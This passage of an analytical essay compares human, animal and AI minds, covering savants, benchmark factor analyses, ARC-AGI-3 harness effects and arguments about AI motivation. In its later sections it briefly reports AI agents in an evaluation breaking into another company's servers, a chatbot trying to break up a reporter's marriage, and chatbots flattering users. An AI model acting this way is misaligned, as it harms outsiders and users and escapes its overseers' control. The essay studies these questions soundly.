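The calculation shows that natural selection could not have shaped a rare combination of genes to work together. Some people could still have such a combination by chance, since one in a million is about 8,000 people alive today. Yudkowsky thinks Einstein may have had a dozen fairly common variants that happened to work well together, on top of nearly the same brain design as everyone else. He also allows for single mutations that break an adaptation, and for differences between the sexes where selection pulls them in opposite directions.

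As evidence, he says that people in every known culture tell stories, make promises, and show joy or anger with the same facial expressions. Psychologists now dispute how uniform the expressions are, but the argument from genes doesn't depend on them.

### Objections to the argument from genes

One of several objections in the comments below the essay was that gene B can spread long before A is universal. Suppose B gives people who also have A 5 per cent more children, and does nothing for anyone else. If a fifth of people have A, B's average advantage is 1 per cent, which is easily enough for natural selection to spread it. This is a good objection to the claim that A has to be nearly universal, but it gets weaker as B depends on more genes. If B needs five other genes, each present in 10 per cent of people, its average advantage is one extra child in two million, and chance will have far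 more influence than selection on whether B spreads.

Another objection was based on *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a gene is an advantage while it is rare and a disadvantage once it is common. Such a gene can persist in part of the population indefinitely. Genes for disease resistance can behave this way, and one reader suggested that genes for personality might too. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that these examples involve single genes. Yudkowsky had already described variation in single genes as small and superficial compared with the machinery that humans share.

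The giant Australian cuttlefish is a more difficult case because its males seem to have two complex mating strategies. Large males guard females, while some smaller males disguise themselves as females and slip past the guards. But every male may carry the genes for both strategies, with size or some other switch determining which he uses. One reader gave the example of his own body, which has the genes for building a uterus but never built one.

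This defence saves the claim about genes but makes it less informative about minds. If everyone can carry instructions for several ways of developing, people with the same instructions can end up very different. Experience can have a similar effect, as another reader pointed out using the example of sumo wrestlers and jockeys.

Small genetic changes can also have large effects on behaviour. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) summarises a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, which accepts that humans have had too little time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving Africa but argues that minor ones can spread quickly. The book's claims about differences between human populations are highly contested, but the point here doesn't depend on them. In one of the book's animal examples, a Russian scientist bred foxes for tameness and within 40 years had foxes that enjoyed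 human company, unlike any wild fox. Forty years is much too short to evolve a new organ or brain system, so selection must have worked mainly with variation the foxes already had.

A reader of the same piece suggested that the most relevant human variation is Asperger's syndrome, because it affects what people value and how they reason about morality. The comment offers no data, but it points to a weakness in inferring similar minds from shared machinery. Two people can have the same parts, with slightly different settings, and still differ greatly in what they notice and care about. Yudkowsky's argument supports the claim that human designs vary little, but it doesn't establish how much human abilities or motives vary.

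### Whether the rest of the space is large

Even if the human dot is small, we need a reason to think that the space around it contains many other kinds of minds. Yudkowsky gives one by counting. If we consider only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits, there are up to 2 to the power of a trillion of them, a number with about 300 billion digits. He infers that any claim about all minds has that many chances to be false, and any claim that some mind has a certain property has that many chances to be true.

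Yudkowsky's argument is a sensible warning against assuming that every mind would do what we would do. But it has the same flaw as Yampolskiy's proof as a measure of variety, because a great many of those designs could differ only in trivial details. The "chances" are also not independent. For example, no computer program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, however many programs we consider. Yudkowsky limits his claim to logically consistent properties, but it can be hard to tell which combinations of abilities are consistent.

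Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, criticises the picture of a dot inside a huge sphere in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He points out that real data described by many variables almost never fill the available space evenly, but cluster on a thin surface within it, called a *manifold*. For example, almost every possible arrangement of coloured dots looks like static, and recognisable photographs are a tiny, highly structured subset.

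Pope thinks the same is true of powerful minds. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers by varying it in only 40 directions. He also argues that few learning methods work well, and that AI developers and evolution both arrived at roughly the same one, learning mostly by prediction and a little by reward. Since AI systems learn largely from human writing, he expects them to be more like us than their architecture would suggest.

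The classifier experiment is weak evidence about minds in general because it shows only that one architecture's solutions to one task lie close to a small subspace. The solutions for a different task or architecture could lie somewhere else. Pope's point about human writing is stronger, but it concerns the systems that people were likely to build soon after 2023. It would not apply to a mind that learned in some other way, so it is mainly an objection to step 4, which is about the AI systems people will build.

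He is clearly right that the size of a space is a poor guide to how different its contents are. Suppose minds vary in 40 independent ways, and humans cover 90 per cent of the range in each. Humans would then fill only 0.9 to the power of 40, or 1.5 per cent, of the total volume, though they would miss just a tenth of the range on any one dimension. If minds varied in only three ways, the same humans would fill 73 per cent. So even if humans occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, other minds could be very strange or only slightly unlike us in many respects at once.

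Even if minds vary along only a few dimensions, humans may not be typical. If minds vary along 40 dimensions and all humans are the same on 37 of them, most of the variety is outside our experience. Pope and Yudkowsky could agree on the number of dimensions and still disagree about how many of them humans vary along.

### Savants as a test

Some of Yudkowsky's readers have proposed savants as a test of his picture of the space of possible minds. If savants can do things that ordinary people could never learn, then a small biological change can move a mind a long way in that space, and we are poor judges of which minds are close to ours. If practice explains the skills, savants have fairly ordinary brains with unusual training, and they tell us little about how far biology can move a mind.

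Ordinary variation probably does not explain most prodigious savants, but either practice or biology could. To show that ordinary people cannot acquire an ability, researchers would have to train them in it for years and see them fail. Researchers have not done this for most savant skills, and where they have tried training, as with calendar calculation and memory for digits, people have often made a lot of progress.

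Absolute pitch is better evidence for a biological difference, but a few adult musicians have acquired it by training. The pictures by dementia patients also do not show a skill that is impossible to acquire by practice. Peek's memory for whole books is the best candidate for such a skill and would matter most to this argument, but it is among the most weakly measured cases.

So savants don't clearly show that a small biological change can give a mind abilities far beyond the ordinary human range, though they don't rule it out. They do provide some evidence for smaller shifts, such as more precise hearing of pitch.

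Neither result would refute Yudkowsky's argument from genes, since he allows that a single change can have large effects. A savant would refute it only by having complex machinery that other people lack, and there is no sign that any savant does. Peek's brain was unusual in that it was missing a major part.

The practice explanation implies that experience alone can move a mind far along one dimension of the space, since training raised the digit span of one student, Steve Faloon, about tenfold. Pope expects this because he thinks that what a mind learns from matters more than its architecture. He suggests that humans are spread more widely among near-future minds than one would think, because people's lives differ greatly while most AI systems learn from similar text.

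### A minimum for the spread of minds

A savant's combination of abilities must be possible because it exists, whatever produced it. The space of possible minds must therefore include at least Christopher, Shereshevsky and every other well-documented case.

This minimum is secure if the records are good. Oliver Sacks's account of twins who exchanged six-digit primes is too poorly documented to extend it. Nor can a case extend it if the apparent weakness comes from an unsuitable test. Some combinations of strengths and weaknesses also depend on other people. Peek could not have lived as he did without his father's care, so his case shows that such a mind can exist with support, but not whether it could survive alone. This may not restrict AI systems much, since people supply their electricity and repair their hardware.

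We can't infer from human variation how much further the space of possible minds extends. Everyone psychologists have tested has a human brain, shares the same evolutionary history, and was raised by other humans. Suppose that nine tenths of the variance in some trait, across all possible minds, were between different kinds of mind, and only a tenth within any one kind. Measuring every human who ever lived (about 100 billion, by Yampolskiy's figure) would capture only that tenth. The standard deviation across all possible minds would be about three times the human one, but the human data would look the same if most of the variance were within each kind.

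The same limit applies to combinations that never occur in people. Suppose we never found anyone who could reason well but could not remember the last minute. Reasoning might require such a memory, or human children might need it only to learn to reason, in which case a mind that acquired its abilities in another way could do without it. To find out which, we would have to understand why the abilities go together or look at nonhuman minds.

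### Octopuses and chimpanzees

Octopuses widen the known range of minds further than any savant does. Their last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system, so their intelligence evolved largely independently of ours. More than half of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. Shanahan describes a report for the British government that checked octopuses against eight criteria for sentience, the capacity to feel, and concluded with high confidence that they meet seven. In 2022 Parliament passed a law that recognises them as sentient. The report's findings are evidence about feeling rather than problem-solving, but together with octopus anatomy they suggest that there is more than one way to build a mind.

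Octopuses are also evidence that nervous systems very different from ours can produce familiar behaviour. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who has watched them for years, reports that they pay close attention to new things, seem playful or stressed at times, and throw objects at one another. Shanahan considers them only moderately exotic, partly because a diver can follow an octopus, look it in the eye and offer it an object. These similarities lend some support to Pope's idea that minds which cope with similar problems end up alike in certain ways. However, all animals have to find food and avoid danger in the same physical world, and an AI system may not.

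Chimpanzees' memory for numerals seemed for a time to be a simpler example of an ability in which another species beats us. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported on Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who saw five numerals on a screen for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them. He then had to touch the squares in numerical order. He got about 80 per cent of the trials right, while university students got about 40 per cent. But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) gave two people similar practice, and both did as well as Ayumu. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) also found that people could match him after training. These studies had too few participants to show that the two species have equal memories, but they remove the main reason for thinking that the chimpanzee's is better.

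## Measurements of ability profiles in AI systems

AI systems are the easiest nonhuman intelligences to test, because researchers can put the same questions to hundreds of them. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) calls chatbots such as ChatGPT *savant systems*, systems that far surpass people in some abilities and have serious deficits in others. These chatbots run on *large language models*, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Schneider counts the chatbots as general intelligences because, unlike chess programs, they can deal with almost any subject.

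Her evidence is a list of examples. A chatbot can write a ten-page paper in seconds, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did much better than the average person on a range of standardised exams. On the other hand, chatbots invent facts, tell users what they want to hear, repeat biases from their training data and sometimes behave erratically. (An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up a reporter's marriage.)

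Inventing facts is the only one of these weaknesses that is clearly a lack of ability. A person could be biased, flattering and erratic and still do well on every test in a battery. The examples also don't show that a chatbot's abilities are more uneven than a person's, since most people have uneven abilities too.

We can measure unevenness in two ways, which can give opposite results. One is to test many models and use factor analysis to see whether their scores rise and fall together. The other is to compare a single model's scores on different abilities with human scores. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on a maths test and 5, 10 and 15 on a memory test. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the differences between the models, even though all three have very poor memories. Factor analysis can't detect a weakness that all the models share, because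 it only uses the differences between them.

### A general factor among language models

Several teams have looked for a general factor among models, using *benchmarks* (standard sets of test questions) in place of the subtests of an IQ test. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks, grouping the benchmarks into four broad abilities. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, one factor accounted for around 66 per cent of the variance, more than the 40 to 60 per cent typical of human test batteries. Ilić and Gignac nevertheless preferred to call it an achievement factor. It resembled crystallised intelligence, and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence.

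*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applies factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from the company Artificial Analysis. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. There was no evidence of a second factor under *parallel analysis*, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than the factors random data would produce.

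Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 of them had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. This is not quite comparable with the 75 per cent, because a principal component includes some of the variance specific to each test. In the earlier example of ten tests that all correlate at 0.5, the first component accounts for 55 per cent of the variance and a common factor for 50.

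Later models tend to be better at everything, which inflates the correlations. Krakauer therefore estimated each model's expected score on each benchmark from its release date, and analysed only the differences from those expected scores. The first component's share fell to 77 per cent, which is still high.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to changes since 2024. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance on the five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77 per cent among seven released in the following six months. Among models released after that, when companies had begun to sell models that work through a problem at length before answering, it accounted for only 64 per cent, on four benchmarks. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension may be appearing that separates long chains of reasoning from breadth of recall.

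But the 64 per cent is hardly evidence, because it comes from just four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models at random, the first component reached 64 per cent about one time in 20, and it would do so more often with only four. He acknowledges that he can't confirm the second dimension, and parallel analysis did not support one in any of the larger groups he tested.

He also argues that the general factor hides specialisation. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that models gain one ability partly at the expense of another. However, the arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same result. The five benchmarks have almost equal loadings, so removing the first component is much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The remainders must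 then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. If the five remainders vary equally, their correlations average −0.25 whatever the models' abilities.

The pattern among the remaining correlations is more informative than their average. Scores in competition mathematics still correlated with those in graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming. This suggests that models have somewhat different strengths, but not that being better at one skill makes them worse at another.

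### Why this factor is not the human one

The strongest reason to doubt that models have something like human g is that they differ so much in size. Krakauer's sources include a model with 7 billion *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training, and one with 405 billion. Larger models trained on more text predict text better and usually score higher on most benchmarks.

Children's test scores show how this could create a general factor. Suppose we gave ten tests to children aged 4 to 16 and didn't adjust the scores for age. If age accounted for three quarters of the variance on each test, and nothing else connected the tests, they would correlate at 0.75. The first component would account for 77.5 per cent of the variance, even though abilities were unrelated among children of the same age. IQ tests avoid this by comparing children only with others their age.

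A language model's size seems to have an effect like that of age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard of language models and found that the dominant factor largely reflected their size. He then built a statistical model in which size contributes to several separate abilities, and those abilities, plus some measurement error, produce the scores. After accounting for complexity, this model fitted the results better than an ordinary factor analysis. The dominant factor also disappeared.

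Krakauer corrects for release date, but companies release small and large models in the same month, so part of the 77 per cent could still come from model size.

Models are also less independent than the people in a psychological study. They learn from overlapping internet text, and many belong to model families from the same few companies. Developers know the popular benchmarks and try to raise their models' scores on them. A comparable human sample would be a few dozen siblings who had read the same books, seen past exam papers, and differed mainly in age.

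Even so, the correlations are evidence against one version of the claim that AI is strange, in which each model has its own random collection of strengths and weaknesses. If that were true, the benchmarks would not correlate like this. Within the range of tasks that developers usually test, a single number is a good guide to which model is better. But we can't use it to determine whether the models share a profile that no human has.

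### The profile of a single model

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues adapted tests of human abilities to compare AI models with people. They define *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They derived ten categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities. Each category contributes up to ten points to a system's score, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

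| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for storing long-term memories are the most striking result. To score above zero, a system has to retain something from recent experience, such as an address the user mentioned earlier in the day or the end of a story from yesterday. GPT-5 contains a huge amount of information from its training, but Hendrycks and colleagues found no appreciable ability to add to it. People with severe amnesia have a similar gap. This profile is nearly the opposite of the typical savant's, since memory was the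 most common special skill in several of the studies of autistic people.

These scores show deficits better than strengths, because no category can go above ten. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics for matching a well-educated adult, and would get the same marks if it were better than every living mathematician. So the table supports only the half of Schneider's claim that concerns deficits. Hendrycks and colleagues say that current systems are far smarter than people on some tasks, but their scale can't measure how much smarter.

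The total also depends on how the categories are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes giving weak abilities more influence, because a person with one extreme deficiency usually has trouble functioning. One way is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root. GPT-5's total would then fall from 57 per cent to zero, because it scored zero for storing memories. That seems too harsh for a system that many people find useful, but equal weighting is also questionable, because it counts speed on simple tasks as much as reasoning.

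*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different problem with the definition, which is that Hendrycks and colleagues don't state whether a system has to show its abilities unprompted. If someone can plan a trip only when another person tells them to start, their score overstates how useful that ability is.

The scores are also out of date. The project's website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and companies have since released many stronger models. The table is better evidence of how unevenly models improve. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, reasoning rose from zero to seven and mathematics from four to ten, while speed and both kinds of long-term memory did not change.

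### What people and models find difficult

Two systems can get the same total on a test and fail at different parts of it. Haznitrama and colleagues looked for such differences by giving ten models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, three tests from clinical psychology:

- Raven's matrices, either as pictures or as patterns of letters and other characters.
- A spatial memory test, in which one opens boxes to find hidden tokens without returning to boxes that cannot contain one.
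- A card-sorting test, in which one has to work out an unstated rule, such as matching by colour, and notice when it changes.

The best models matched or exceeded the human range on the written versions of all three tests, but most did much worse on the picture versions. People did the reverse on Raven's matrices, solving about 81 per cent of the picture puzzles in an earlier study but only 43 or 44 per cent of the written ones. Only nine people tried the written puzzles, so the human average on them is uncertain, but people clearly did better with pictures.

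A language model retains nothing from earlier requests, so Haznitrama and colleagues adapted the spatial memory test by supplying a record of all earlier moves. People given the same record scored 0.98 out of 1. Several models scored close to zero on the harder picture version, even with the record. The researchers conclude that people have trouble remembering information, while models have trouble using information they already have.

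GPT-5's results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that its main problem was probably reading the picture. Its score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it also received a written description, although the description contained no new information.

Some models were also inconsistent in a way that people rarely are. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of an easy picture version, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so the average doesn't reflect a stable level of ability.

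Haznitrama and colleagues also calculated how closely what was hard for each model matched what was hard for people. The score between two people was typically about 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 0.79 and GPT-5 scored 0.72, but the other eight models scored near zero or below, so they tended to do relatively well where people did badly. These eight fit Chilson and Schwitzgebel's description of strange intelligence. The other two are harder to reconcile with it, because they suggest that a model's pattern of errors may become more human as it improves. Ten models and three tests are too few to extrapolate from in either direction.

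The tests do not all measure the factor that links ordinary benchmarks. A model's overall score on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with its average on 11 benchmarks, but for picture matrices alone the correlation was only 0.09. In people, by contrast, Raven's matrices are one of the best measures of g. Even if the calculation for picture matrices included all ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. It would be worth repeating the analysis with a hundred models to narrow that range.

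### When the leading models change places

Even with a general factor, models can often rank differently on different benchmarks. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.75, two models chosen at random will be in opposite orders on them about 23 per cent of the time. Among models with the same overall level, the order on one benchmark doesn't help predict the order on the other, so half of the pairs will be in opposite orders. The leading models, whose rankings get the most attention, are close in overall level, so their order often changes from one benchmark to another.

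Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 swapped places in November 2026 on Arena, a website where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives these ratings:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 1527 | 1502 |
| Front-end programming (building web pages) | 1769 | 1822 |

On the usual scale for such ratings, users would prefer Gemini's answer about 54% of the time overall, and Claude's about 58% of the time for web pages. Both differences are larger than the stated margins of error, but the two Claude ratings come from different settings of the model. The votes measure which answers users like, and those may not be the correct ones.

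In a third ranking, an index from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. So even the choice of best overall model depends on who combines the results and how. Similarly, Dhar and colleagues had found that the earlier models that did best on ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles meant to test general intelligence, were not necessarily the ones users preferred or the best at practical tasks such as answering questions.

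### How the test set-up changes the profile

The newest test in that series, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. A player has to explore, work out what to do and remember what happened. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September 2026, in a run that cost $26,000. In ARC Prize's July results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent.

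The same model's score can vary by even more than this large gap between two models, depending on its *harness*, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it keeps in memory. Astra's 62.7 per cent comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. On the same day, ARC Prize measured Astra at 99.9 per cent with another harness, which uses memory features designed by OpenAI. The choice of harness therefore determines whether Astra appears to have a clear weakness in unfamiliar games or practically none.

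OpenAI had already noticed this effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company was puzzled that the model did so badly at puzzle games when, by OpenAI's account, it had settled an old problem in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor results to the official harness, which discarded the model's earlier reasoning. Keeping that reasoning, and condensing older material when it got too long, tripled the score. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

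OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion. The higher figure isn't necessarily the true one. A standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives them all the same conditions, while a tailored harness is better for finding out what one model can do with suitable support. Psychologists face the same choice when testing autistic children who can't complete a Wechsler test but do well on Raven's matrices. In both cases, some of the apparent gap in ability came from a mismatch between the test and the test-taker.

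### Where the savant comparison fits and where it misleads

Schneider is right that current AI systems combine abilities that rarely occur together in people. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. The comparison with savants is also a useful warning against inferring one ability from another. Hearing Kim Peek recite a book was no basis for assuming that he could button his shirt, and a model's exam results are just as poor a guide to whether it can keep track of boxes in a picture.

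The comparison misleads in other respects, even setting aside autistic people's objections to the savant label. A savant has a human brain and body, and grew up among other people. Christopher, the savant with a gift for languages, gets lost easily, but he can recognise objects, remember yesterday's conversation and decide for himself what to do next. He has many other ordinary abilities that nobody thinks to list. We can't assume that a language model has such abilities, so when it fails at something, we have less idea what else it will fail at than we would with a savant.

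Savants are also exceptions among people, whereas GPT-5's profile seems fairly typical of language models of its time. Its strengths are broad, covering knowledge, writing and mathematics, and its gaps are more specific, while savants usually have one or two strong abilities and a generally low level in the rest.

The most important difference for predictions is that AI ability profiles can change within months, whereas savants often keep the same strengths and difficulties for decades. When the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles appeared in March 2026, no leading model scored above about half a per cent. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in a competition on an earlier version of the puzzles rose from 24 to 91 per cent in a year. It also reports that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has reached 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a tailored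 harness.

This improvement came from companies replacing one model with another, not from any single model getting better. But the effect is the same for anyone relying on AI systems to stay bad at something. Some weaknesses last longer. Schneider listed invented facts as a deficit in 2024, and a year later Hendrycks and colleagues still gave GPT-5 no points for avoiding them. A list of current gaps is therefore weak evidence about what AI will be unable to do next year, unless we know why a particular gap exists.

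### Unusual intelligence and moral status

Strange ability profiles also make it harder to decide how we should treat AI systems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that if intelligence or the ability to reason matters morally in itself, a highly intelligent system could deserve moral consideration even if its intelligence is nothing like ours. But if intelligence matters only because it tends to accompany something else, such as sentience or membership of a moral community, we have to be more careful, because the two may not occur together in an unfamiliar mind.

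The measurements give some support to this caution. Reasoning and the ability to form new memories normally occur together in people but did not in GPT-5. A link between intelligence and feeling could also fail to hold in AI systems, and no benchmark would reveal it.

We don't use test scores to judge whether people can feel. Peek and Christopher did very badly on parts of their IQ tests, but nobody doubts for that reason that they could feel pain, because they have human nervous systems. The British report on octopuses likewise used criteria for sentience rather than just measuring intelligence. AI systems don't share our biology, and there is no agreed list of criteria for judging whether they are sentient. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent doesn't settle whether it feels anything, and we still wouldn't know this about a future model that scored 100 per cent on all ten of Hendrycks's categories.

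## What human analogies can and cannot tell us about AI motivation

A system can pursue a goal without feeling anything. As far as anyone knows, a chess program has no feelings about winning, but it blocks threats, switches to another plan when one fails, and usually checkmates its opponent. In this behavioural sense, a system has a goal if it keeps bringing about the same result by different routes as circumstances change. This sense is enough to assess the second half of step 4, the claim that nobody can infer an AI's motives from human ones.

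People often try to, and they reach opposite conclusions:

- Intelligent people seek dominance, so intelligent AI will too.
- Many brilliant people have no wish to dominate anyone, so AI won't either.
- Savants combine great ability with little ambition, so a very capable AI can be a harmless tool.

### Intelligence and the wish for power

The link between intelligence and dominance is weak even in people. Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies (2004) combined 151 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership. Someone with an IQ of 130 would therefore be about half a standard deviation above average as a leader. Leadership here means becoming a leader and performing well as one, which can differ from how much a person wants power.

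Even if intelligence and liking status were more strongly correlated in humans, we would still need a reason to expect the same correlation outside our species. Nearly all intelligent people like sweet food, but nobody concludes that an intelligent machine will, because we like sugar as a result of our ancestors' need for calories. If we like status because it helped our ancestors have children, then our liking it doesn't give us a reason to expect that an intelligent machine will too.

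The psychologist Steven Pinker made the opposite case in 2015, in response to a question from the website Edge about machines that think. He wrote that people who imagine AI conquest project an alpha-male psychology onto intelligence. His counterexample was women, who are as intelligent as men and have shown much less interest in conquest.

A single intelligent person with no desire to dominate is enough to refute the claim that intelligence must bring that desire, but doesn't show that AI will lack it. People who don't seek power often have reasons that might not apply to an AI system, such as affection for others, fear of punishment, or the likelihood of failing. People also differ, so a few ruthless ones live among many who can restrain them. But a company can run thousands of copies of one AI model, and they will all share any unwanted tendency it has.

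Yudkowsky warns against claims about all possible minds, and Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* applies this warning to AI. The warning counts equally against "AI will seek dominance" and "AI will not seek dominance".

### Why savants are a poor test of harmlessness

There is little evidence that savants lack ambition. Kim Peek learned to repeat a literal-minded answer because it got a laugh, so he cared what other people thought of him. Christopher spends most of his waking hours on languages, which suggests a very strong motive. Savants need food, comfort and company like anyone else, and many are deeply attached to the people who look after them.

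We can't learn much from savants about whether goals and intelligence are independent, because to measure how two things are related, we need both to vary. Savants differ enormously from other people in ability, but their basic needs are much the same as everyone's. A study of whether height affects income would have the same problem if everyone in it earned the same salary.

Savants may also be harmless for reasons unrelated to their motives. Peek couldn't manage his own household, so he would have struggled to take control of other people's affairs even if he had wanted to. A system with broad abilities would not have that limitation, and current language models have broader strengths than a savant. A tool with no ambition can also do a great deal of damage for an ambitious owner.

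### When motivation itself changes

Some brain injuries change motivation but leave intelligence largely intact, so they are better evidence. In 1984 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three patients with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help start actions. The patients had normal intellectual abilities and little or no trouble moving, but they hardly did anything on their own. They became active again when someone prompted them.

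People with severe intellectual disabilities usually have strong wants, so together with Laplane's patients they form a double dissociation between ability and initiative. One weakness of this evidence is that a psychologist who gives an intelligence test also prompts the patient, so the patient can get a normal score without starting anything.

These patients resemble a chatbot that is idle until someone types a question. Without prompting, they couldn't run a business or finish a long project, even though they could reason about one. This is a reason to doubt that such a chatbot could do everything a motivated person does. Perhaps work that lasts for weeks needs something like initiative, either from the worker or from someone who keeps giving instructions.

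Intelligence is almost useless for predicting whether a person cares about others. People with many psychopathic traits have different motives from most people, in that they feel little remorse or concern for others. If intelligence made people kinder or crueler, these traits would correlate clearly with IQ. Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019) found an average correlation of only −0.07, so a person with an IQ of 130 would be on average 0.14 standard deviations less psychopathic than a person with an IQ of 100.

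Even so, a psychopath wants familiar things, such as money, sex, status and excitement. These cases show that human motives can vary a lot without much change in intelligence, but not that intelligence could serve a goal no human has ever had.

### The case that we project primate motives

Tooby thinks that fears about AI come from our own evolutionary history. In his view, natural selection kept a program in the brain only if it regulated behaviour in a way that produced descendants, and programs for competing over rank met that test. We therefore imagine "primate dominance dramas" among machines that have no such history. He calls animals like us "motivated intelligences capable of taking action", and argued in 2015 that AI systems were not, because their motives were trivial and unconnected to any overall picture of the world, and they could do only a few things, such as run a refinery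 or turn off a furnace.

The claim that AI systems can barely act is no longer true. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using computers) ran for days in an OpenAI evaluation, divided up work among hundreds of copies, and broke into another company's servers. Tooby also wrote that turning AI systems into motivated agents would be "insane", so his reassurance depended on nobody doing it. Companies have since worked hard to build agents because they are useful. He may still be right about where dominance comes from, but that no longer implies that AI systems are safe.

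The engineer Drexler (2025) gives a more careful version in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and an animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no descendants. Self-preservation therefore underlies everything else an animal does. In AI development, selection acts on other things:

- Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on tasks.
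- Researchers keep the architectures and training methods that work well.
- Companies deploy the systems that people find useful.

None of these gives a system a reward for continuing to exist. Drexler expects the default result to be what he calls *responsive agency*, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or role. He compares this to breeding domestic animals. He worries most that systems selected for pleasing people will get very good at it, as social media feeds did, and that this will harm people's judgement and independence.

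The analogy with domestication only partly supports Drexler. Breeders get the traits they select for, along with any that come with them. Dairy bulls are thoroughly domesticated but still kill farmers, because breeders selected for milk yield and not for docility in bulls. Drexler accepts that training on interactive tasks, imitation of people or commercial pressure could produce self-preserving behaviour in AI. He calls this *contingent*, meaning that developers could prevent it by designing and training systems differently. That is an important difference from an inborn drive, but it is reassuring only if developers do prevent the behaviour.

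In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry draws on Drexler to argue that the word "goal" misleads us, because evolved creatures have lasting drives tied to a sense of self, while programmed systems have narrow targets that depend on context and do nothing unless asked. He thinks a language model can't even deceive in the full sense, because nothing about its future depends on whether the deception works. A moth with false eyes on its wings, by contrast, spreads its genes if the eyes fool birds.

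This account of how moths differ from models seems right. But someone who loses money because of a false statement is no better off if the system that produced it had nothing to gain, and Boudry agrees that the mere appearance of deception can be worrying. Readers commenting on his essay raised the July break-in as a counterexample. One argued that agents now pursue goals for much longer than they did a year earlier, so the picture of a system waiting passively for input is becoming outdated.

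### Arguments that do not start from people

Many people who worry about AI base their argument on the orthogonality thesis combined with instrumental convergence, rather than on an analogy with humans.

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The usual argument is that working out how to get something is a different job from deciding what to get. Programmers could reverse the scoring in a strong chess program so that losing positions score highest. The program would search as deeply as before and be very good at forcing its opponent to win.

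The word "almost" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't have the goal of improving a country's constitution, for example, because it couldn't represent that goal. Some philosophers also believe that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Psychopaths are weak evidence against this view, since they often know what other people consider wrong and are not moved by it. A defender could reply that psychopaths don't really understand morality.

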